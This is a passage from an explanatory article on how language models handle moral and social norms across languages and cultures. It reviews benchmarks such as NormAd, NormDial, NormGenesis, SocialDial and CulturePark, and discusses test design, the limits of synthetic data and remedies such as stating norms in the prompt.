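| Uneven reasoning | Some steps get more attention in one language | Explanations in English and Spanish spent more time on consequences and the final decision |
| Loss of moral signal | Morally relevant words fade from the explanation | Words linked to several values became much rarer near the end of Arabic and Russian explanations |
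| Tilted values | The values behind the verdicts don't match those of local people | Words about care went with approval in four languages but not in Hindi or Spanish |

The evidence that reasoning differs across languages is weaker than the evidence that verdicts do. In the revised version, one model wrote the explanations and another labelled the theories and steps in them. The conclusions also changed between versions. The first emphasised a contrast between reasoning from duty in South Asian languages and reasoning from outcomes in Western ones, whereas the revised paper finds that reasoning varies much less across languages than verdicts do.

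Farid and colleagues compared the models' choices on UniMoral with the moral values of the people who had judged the same dilemmas. How much people valued care didn't predict the models' choices in any language, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi no value did. The researchers conclude that the models don't adapt to local values. But with 194 dilemmas per language, the test could easily miss a modest link. It also needs a human comparison, because people's answers to a values questionnaire may not predict their own choices either.

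### Telling the model the local norm

A developer can try to avoid the problem by stating the norm in the prompt. NormAd, a benchmark by Abhinav Rao and colleagues (2024), tests this with about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The model judges whether someone's behaviour in a story is acceptable. The prompt sometimes includes the specific norm and sometimes only the country and a general value.

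When given the norm, the best models answered fewer than 82% of the questions correctly, compared with more than 95% for people. When given only the country and a general value, the best models scored below 60%, while people still scored above 90%. So the models lacked many local norms and made mistakes in applying even the ones they were given. They also adapted better to English-speaking cultures than to those of the Global South.

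These results are from 2024 and may underestimate current models, but they show that a specific rule helps a great deal. UniMoral's cultural profiles helped much less, probably because an individualism score, unlike a rule about shoes indoors, doesn't specify what to do in a particular house.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 96% in French even without being given the norm, so it rarely needed the information. Its high French scores therefore don't show that applying a stated norm is easy. NormAd is a harder test because its norms are less likely to be familiar.

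A model may also be able to predict a local norm without applying it in its own answers. Farid and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ramezani and Xu that found a mismatch between the ethics in models' own answers and the norms the models inferred for 75 countries. In such cases, a user might get a better answer by asking what people in Senegal would think than by asking what is right.

### Why language is a poor guide to culture

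Most of these experiments vary the language because translating a question is easy. But a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, La Paz or Los Angeles. The annotators who judged the norms in *Histoires Morales* all lived in France, though French has about 321 million speakers. If a model applies the norms of France to everyone who writes in French, it repeats the mistake of applying American norms to everyone.

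The reverse mistake, assuming that norms change with language, is just as likely. An Indian user may write in English at work and in Hindi at home, but the norms of her office don't change when she switches. English text may also come from her own culture. Most of the English pages that matched OLMo-2's Hindi answers came from India or dealt with Indian matters, and one was an Indian court judgment. Farid and colleagues say they don't treat language as a direct proxy for culture.

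Knowing the country would help, but people in one country also disagree. The four annotators who split evenly on some of the immoral actions in *Histoires Morales* were all native French speakers living in France, and a wider sample of the population would probably have disagreed more often. UniMoral's participants are also a particular group, since they had all signed up to a platform for paid online studies. A label based on their answers is the majority choice among a few such people, so calling it "the Hindi view" greatly overstates what it shows.

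Models seem to handle moral disagreement between people badly. According to Farid and colleagues, a 2026 study by Russo and others found that models reproduce people's judgements more reliably when people agree, and draw on a narrower range of values than people do. A model advising someone on a family quarrel therefore needs more information than the person's country. It can ask who is involved and what they expect of each other.

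### Local norms or a shared core

Even perfect information about local norms would not settle whether a model should follow them. One position is that it should, because people have to live with the consequences of breaking the norms around them and have had more say in those norms than in the choices of a foreign AI company. Users can also lose a job or a friendship by following advice that ignores local expectations, even if the principle behind it is admirable.

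The opposing position is that a model should keep the same core values everywhere and adapt only its manners. Local norms can be unjust, and the people they harm often have the least influence over them. A young woman who asks how to refuse a marriage her family has arranged may not want to hear what most people in her town think. A model can respect her situation by telling her what her family is likely to expect, but it would be taking the family's side if it urged her to obey.

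Both positions raise a question that data alone can't settle. Someone who favours local norms has to decide whose norms count as local, and a majority of three online workers is a poor basis for that decision. Choosing a shared core means deciding what belongs in it, with the risk of treating one country's habits as universal. The French results suggest that two Western countries share many everyday norms, but they can't show that the rest of the world shares them too.

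The choice determines which answers count as wrong. Suppose that everyone at Maya's workplace, including the manager, accepts that friends cover for each other. If the model should follow local norms, a lecture on honesty is a wrong answer and the hospital story may be acceptable. If honesty belongs to the core, writing the story is wrong there too. The model should still adapt how Jonas says no, perhaps by suggesting that he speak to Maya in private or ask an older colleague to help.

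Tests also have to reflect this choice. Under the local view, an evaluator needs judgements from each place and should expect some verdicts to differ. Under the core view, the evaluator should treat a difference on lying or violence as a warning, and use local judgements only for questions such as how to address a manager.

The five types of failure look different under each view. Under the local view, more talk of duty in Hindi is a fault only if Hindi speakers reason differently. UniMoral gives some reason to think they do, since its Hindi speakers put particular weight on rights. Under the core view, the extra talk of duty hardly matters as long as the verdict is right. But the Arabic answer about the trainer is wrong under both views, because only the language of the question changed.

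## Building and testing the data for several cultures

Developers need good evidence of local norms before they can decide whether a model should follow them. Translated stories leave out norms that the original writers didn't think of, so researchers have begun to build dialogues for each culture. They usually choose a source of norms, generate scenarios and dialogues with a language model, label the turns that follow or break a norm, and ask members of the culture to check the results.

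### From a list of norms to labelled dialogues

Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *NORMDIAL*, used ChatGPT to build a dataset of Chinese and American conversations in four steps:

1. **Norms.** They started with a list from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies language data for research. It has ten categories, such as apologies and criticism, with five Chinese norms in each. ChatGPT added more Chinese norms, then wrote an American equivalent for each one or described how American practice differs. Annotators with at least ten years' experience of each culture corrected or removed faulty norms, leaving 133 Chinese and 134 American ones.
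2. **Scenarios.** ChatGPT listed ten settings for each norm, such as colleagues in an office, and expanded them into detailed situations.
3. **Dialogues.** It turned each situation into a conversation between two people in which someone keeps or breaks the norm. This produced 4,231 dialogues with 29,550 turns.
4. **Labels.** In a separate step, it labelled each turn as keeping the norm, breaking it or having nothing to do with it.

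Under one Chinese norm, a junior person who receives a compliment from a senior can reply that they still have many shortcomings and will learn from their seniors. In the American version, the junior thanks the senior graciously.

Annotators rated the dialogues from 1 to 5, alongside 20 in each language that native speakers had written for comparison.

| Dialogues | Natural | Native-sounding | Coherent | Interesting |
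|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 3.78 | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.66 |
| People, Chinese | 4.50 | 4.60 | 4.55 | 4.25 |
| ChatGPT, English | 4.41 | 4.78 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| People, English | 4.15 | 4.95 | 4.20 | 3.95 |

ChatGPT's English dialogues scored higher than the human ones on three of the four measures, but its Chinese dialogues scored lower on all four. The method therefore worked worse in Chinese, for which researchers already had less data because most earlier norm corpora were American.

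Three annotators checked whether each situation in a sample matched its norm. They rejected 14 of the 54 situations meant to show an American norm being broken, but none of the 56 for Chinese norms. American norms may be harder to break because many are permissive. The researchers removed mismatched situations from the final version.

The turn labels were much worse. Two annotators corrected the labels in 200 dialogues per language and found that only 54% of the Chinese turns ChatGPT had marked as violations were violations, and only 51% of the English ones. Many of the others only led up to the violation. The rest of the dataset probably contains similar mistakes, and a model trained on those labels could learn to treat harmless remarks as rude.

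### Adding the repair of a violation

*NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) added dialogues in which someone breaks a norm, notices and makes amends. A dialogue that ends with the offence doesn't show how people recover from it. For example, if the manager finds out that Jonas lied about the hospital, Jonas needs to know what to say next.

The dataset covers American English, Chinese and Korean, with 120 norms per language in NormDial's ten categories plus empathy and respect. The Korean norms came from prompting a model with South Korean answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. The American and Chinese norms were adapted from NormDial to match the Korean ones, and native speakers or cultural experts checked all three sets. GPT-4.1 then wrote 10,800 dialogues, with 1,200 per language for each of three types: keeping a norm, breaking it, and breaking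 then repairing it.

The model's first drafts in Korean and Chinese often had the wrong tone. Characters in the Korean drafts nodded too often, mixed up levels of politeness or lectured their friends. Hong and colleagues corrected some of the model's output to make a few good examples, then showed the model the most similar ones when it revised each situation, before it wrote the dialogue. The average language score rose from 3.59 to 4.91 out of 5 in Korean and from 3.60 to 4.93 in Chinese.

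Six graduate students, four Korean and two Chinese, also rated the finished dialogues. In both languages, they gave the repair dialogues average scores of at least 4.4 out of 5 on every measure, including how well the dialogues followed social norms. But all 36 of the students' average scores are multiples of one-eighth, which would be very unlikely if each were an average over the 100 sampled dialogues. Each score may therefore come from as few as eight ratings.

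Hong and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the dialogues that follow a norm and compared them with models trained on NormDial. In Chinese, native speakers preferred the new model's replies in 77% of cases, the NormDial model's in 18% and those of the model without fine-tuning in 5%. In English, a language model judged the replies and preferred the new models' at rates ranging from 65% for two of the models to 51%, nearly a tie, for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

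To test the repair dialogues, Hong and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on a mixture of all three types and gave it 100 openings from ProsocialDialog in which someone says something unacceptable. People preferred its replies to those of a model trained on NormDial by 82% to 18%. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the repair dialogues, but the two datasets also differ in the model that wrote them and in the revision step. A fair test would replace only the repair dialogues with other dialogues from the same dataset.

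### How far synthetic dialogues can replace human ones

*SocialDial* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2023) collected dialogues about Chinese social norms. Ten students wrote 1,563 dialogues about greetings, requests, apologies, persuasion and criticism, and ChatGPT wrote another 4,870. Sixteen other students judged the dialogues natural and coherent in more than 70% of their ratings, whether people or ChatGPT had written them.

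That similarity didn't carry over to training. The researchers trained a Chinese version of RoBERTa to find turns that break a norm and tested it on unseen human-written dialogues. They measured F1, which is high only if a model finds most violations and raises few false alarms.

| Training data | F1 out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Human-written only | 20.7 |
| Synthetic only | 8.8 |
| Both | 44.1 |

Synthetic dialogues alone were nearly useless, but adding them to human ones more than doubled the score. Zhan and colleagues attribute the poor result from synthetic dialogues alone to differences in content. For example, 88% of the synthetic dialogues are set in formal situations, compared with 36% of the human ones. The prompts specified the situation, so better prompts could reduce this difference. The results also show why naturalness ratings are a poor substitute for testing on human-written conversations.

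### Debates between simulated cultures

*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) uses 4,100 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys, such as whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life. GPT-3.5 plays both Lily, from an English-speaking culture, and a partner from one of eight other cultures, such as Abdul from Arabic culture. The two debate each question over several turns, and the prompt includes the survey answer for the partner's culture. Without that answer, Abdul's opinions contradicted those of Arab respondents.

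GPT-4 then extracts the partner's opinions and compares them with the survey answer. It drops irrelevant opinions and rewrites contradictory ones, and a program removes near-duplicates. The resulting 41,000 samples are used to fine-tune a separate GPT-3.5 model for each culture.

The main test was content moderation, which includes detecting hate speech, abuse and spam. The fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 in five of the eight cultures. The average F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.69 in Chinese, but only from 0.59 to 0.60 in Portuguese. Part of the Chinese test is spam detection, which shows little about whether a model understands Chinese norms.

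The researchers also tested whether the debates were needed. They asked GPT-4 to list ten reasons for each survey answer and trained a model on those lists. Models trained on GPT-3.5's debates did better in the three cultures tested. This is some evidence that interaction helps, although GPT-4's extraction and checking of the debates may account for part of the difference.

### When the data records the model's picture of a culture

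If the same model writes the norms, the dialogues and the labels, it can invent a custom and then illustrate it convincingly. Members of the culture can reject an invented custom, but they rarely notice what is missing, as with the French translations. NormDial's American norms all began as responses to Chinese ones, so an American norm with no Chinese counterpart was unlikely to be included. NormGenesis then adapted NormDial's norms to match its Korean list, so it may have the same gap.

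The instructions can also exaggerate differences between cultures. NormDial used a prompt for norms specific to China, and annotators removed those that weren't specific enough. This makes sense for studying cultural differences. But a model trained only on the resulting data would get examples of Chinese people mostly in situations where they differ from Americans, and might respond with ceremony and attention to hierarchy when a Chinese user wants a quick answer.

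CulturePark provides the clearest evidence of stereotyping. One extracted opinion reads, "The Arabian equates their parents' happiness and satisfaction to their own success." This presents a common survey answer as a fact about every Arab. GPT-4 rewrites opinions that contradict the survey answer, so the training data can include almost no Arabs who disagree with it. In a small study, 24 people learned about other cultures from either CulturePark's models or GPT-4. Those who used CulturePark's models scored closer to national averages on a values questionnaire and were more satisfied, partly because GPT-4 seemed vague. But a confident generalisation can satisfy learners and bring them closer to a national average without helping them understand any particular person.

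In the American dialogues from NormGenesis, the most common repair is an explanation, then an apology, then an offer to make up for the harm. The most common Chinese repair starts with the apology, and the most common Korean one starts with an expression of empathy. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that the method captures cultural differences. These patterns could match how people in each culture apologize, but GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues, so the counts reflect how GPT-4.1 writes apologies for each culture. Comparing the dialogues with recordings of real apologies could settle the question.

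None of the rating scales described for these four datasets covers stereotyping. A developer could ask local people to list their own norms before seeing the model's, which would reveal omissions, and then ask how many people they know would act like the character in a dialogue. If they can usually think only of a grandfather, the dataset relies on an outdated stereotype, which a score for naturalness would miss.

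### A transfer test

To find out whether training on one culture's data helps in another, researchers can train one copy of a model on data from culture A and another on data from culture B, then test both copies on both cultures. Local people who had no part in the training data should write the test items and decide the answers. Here are some illustrative scores, with two possible outcomes for the model trained on B:

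| Training data | Test from A | Test from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| B, if the norms differ | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| B, if test B is harder | 0.79 | 0.71 |

To tell whether the drop in the first row reflects imperfect transfer of A's norms, we also need the scores of the model trained on B. If it scores 0.79 on test A and 0.71 on test B, both models do worse on test B, and the drop is not evidence about transfer. If it scores 0.71 on test A and 0.77 on test B, each model beats the other by 0.07 on its own culture's test, as we would expect if the two cultures' data teach different norms.

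Small tests can't measure such gaps reliably. With 400 separate items in each test, the 95% margin of error for the gap between 0.78 and 0.70 is

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 400 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 400) ≈ 0.06.

The gap is therefore 0.08 ± 0.06. With 200 items per culture, the margin grows to nearly 0.09, so the interval includes zero. If the true gap is 0.08, a test with 200 items per culture would detect it less than half the time, and one with 400 would detect it about three quarters of the time.

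Comparing the two models on the same test is more precise because they answer the same items. Suppose that on test A's 400 items, the model trained on A is right and the other wrong on 44, and the reverse happens on 16. The difference in accuracy is still 0.07, but the margin of error is about 0.04 instead of the 0.06 that separate sets of items would give.

The items also have to test different things. NormDial has about 16 dialogues per norm, so 400 dialogues could cover just 25 norms. A model that misunderstands one norm will probably fail on several of the dialogues about it. If results for dialogues about the same norm have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 dialogues provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the margin doubles to 0.12.

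The test also needs a control, because a model may improve by learning the format of the questions. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, gave models 12 examples from one of 13 Arab countries and tested the models on customs across all 13. On multiple-choice questions, putting these examples in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 52% to an average of 69%. But 12 examples about the United States also raised it to 69%, and examples from two Indonesian provinces raised it to 69% and 71%.

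Any 12 examples may improve a model's accuracy by showing it how to answer this kind of question. This is a likelier explanation for the results of Almheiri and colleagues than their conclusion that cultural common sense transfers well beyond the Arab world. When the test instead compared the probabilities of possible endings, Arab examples raised accuracy from 33% to 36% and American ones to 35%. Examples can also reduce accuracy, as when ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, fell from 70% to 55% on the multiple-choice questions with Arab examples in its prompt.

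A model trained on Chinese dialogues may do better on a Chinese test just because it has read more Chinese, so experiments also need a control for language. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) trains one copy of a model on general Arabic text and compares it with copies trained on Arab culture or on poetry and proverbs. A transfer test could likewise add a copy trained on general text in each language.

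### What the remedies cost

Collecting separate data for each culture is the most direct remedy, and human writing may take less time than researchers assume. NormDial's writers took more than an hour on average to produce 20 dialogues. At that rate, 1,000 dialogues would take at least 50 hours, which is manageable for one culture, but doing the same for 75 cultures would take at least 3,750 hours. SocialDial's results suggest a compromise in which people write a core set and a model extends it. CulturePark trains a separate model for each culture, which means someone has to decide which model a user gets, and that is difficult when a user such as an Arab student in Berlin might reasonably want neither the Arabic model nor the German one.

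Stating the norm in the prompt requires no training. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 9,261 situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a present, and the documented norm is not to open gifts straight away. The table shows how often three models gave advice that followed the documented norms.

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
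|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| Country and correct norm | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Country and opposite norm | 18% | 16% | 43% |

As in NormAd, giving the model a correct norm helps, though partly because the norm nearly states the answer in this test. Giving it a wrong norm is worse than giving it none, even when the model would have given the right advice from the country alone. When the researchers blocked the stated norm inside the model, it usually gave the right advice again, so the model had the knowledge but the prompt had overridden it. A developer who retrieves norms from the web therefore needs a reliable source.

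Arif and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on examples with wrong norms. The models then gave the right advice 85–93% of the time when the prompt contained the opposite norm, even for countries not in the training data, and did only slightly worse with correct norms. But advice counted as right if it matched what a published country profile describes as usual. An Indonesian user may say, truthfully, that her family always opens presents at once, and a model trained to reject such claims might correct her. Before using this training, a developer should test whether the model still accepts what people say about their own families.

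The remaining remedy is to train on the range of people's answers, as SALT does. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) did this with 1,506 survey questions put to Americans. On one question, 54% called education spending a top priority, 34% called it important but not a top priority, and the rest ranked it lower or opposed it. Jo trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to give each option a probability equal to its share of the answers. On new questions, the average distance between the model's answers and people's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. Only making the original model less certain, without this training, reduced the distance to 0.17.

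This method needs many answers to every question, which are expensive to collect for new dialogues but cheap where a large survey already exists. It also made the model do worse on a general knowledge test, and a version trained on answers from a game show often told the first half of a joke and stopped. More importantly, Jo's data comes from one country, so the experiment doesn't test transfer between cultures.

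Separate datasets and stated norms both tend to give each country one correct answer. CulturePark could address this weakness by using the same surveys to represent disagreement within a country. If 70% of respondents agreed with a statement, 70% of the simulated partners could defend it and the rest could argue against it. A model trained on those debates could tell a user what most people in her country would expect, and that her own family may well differ.
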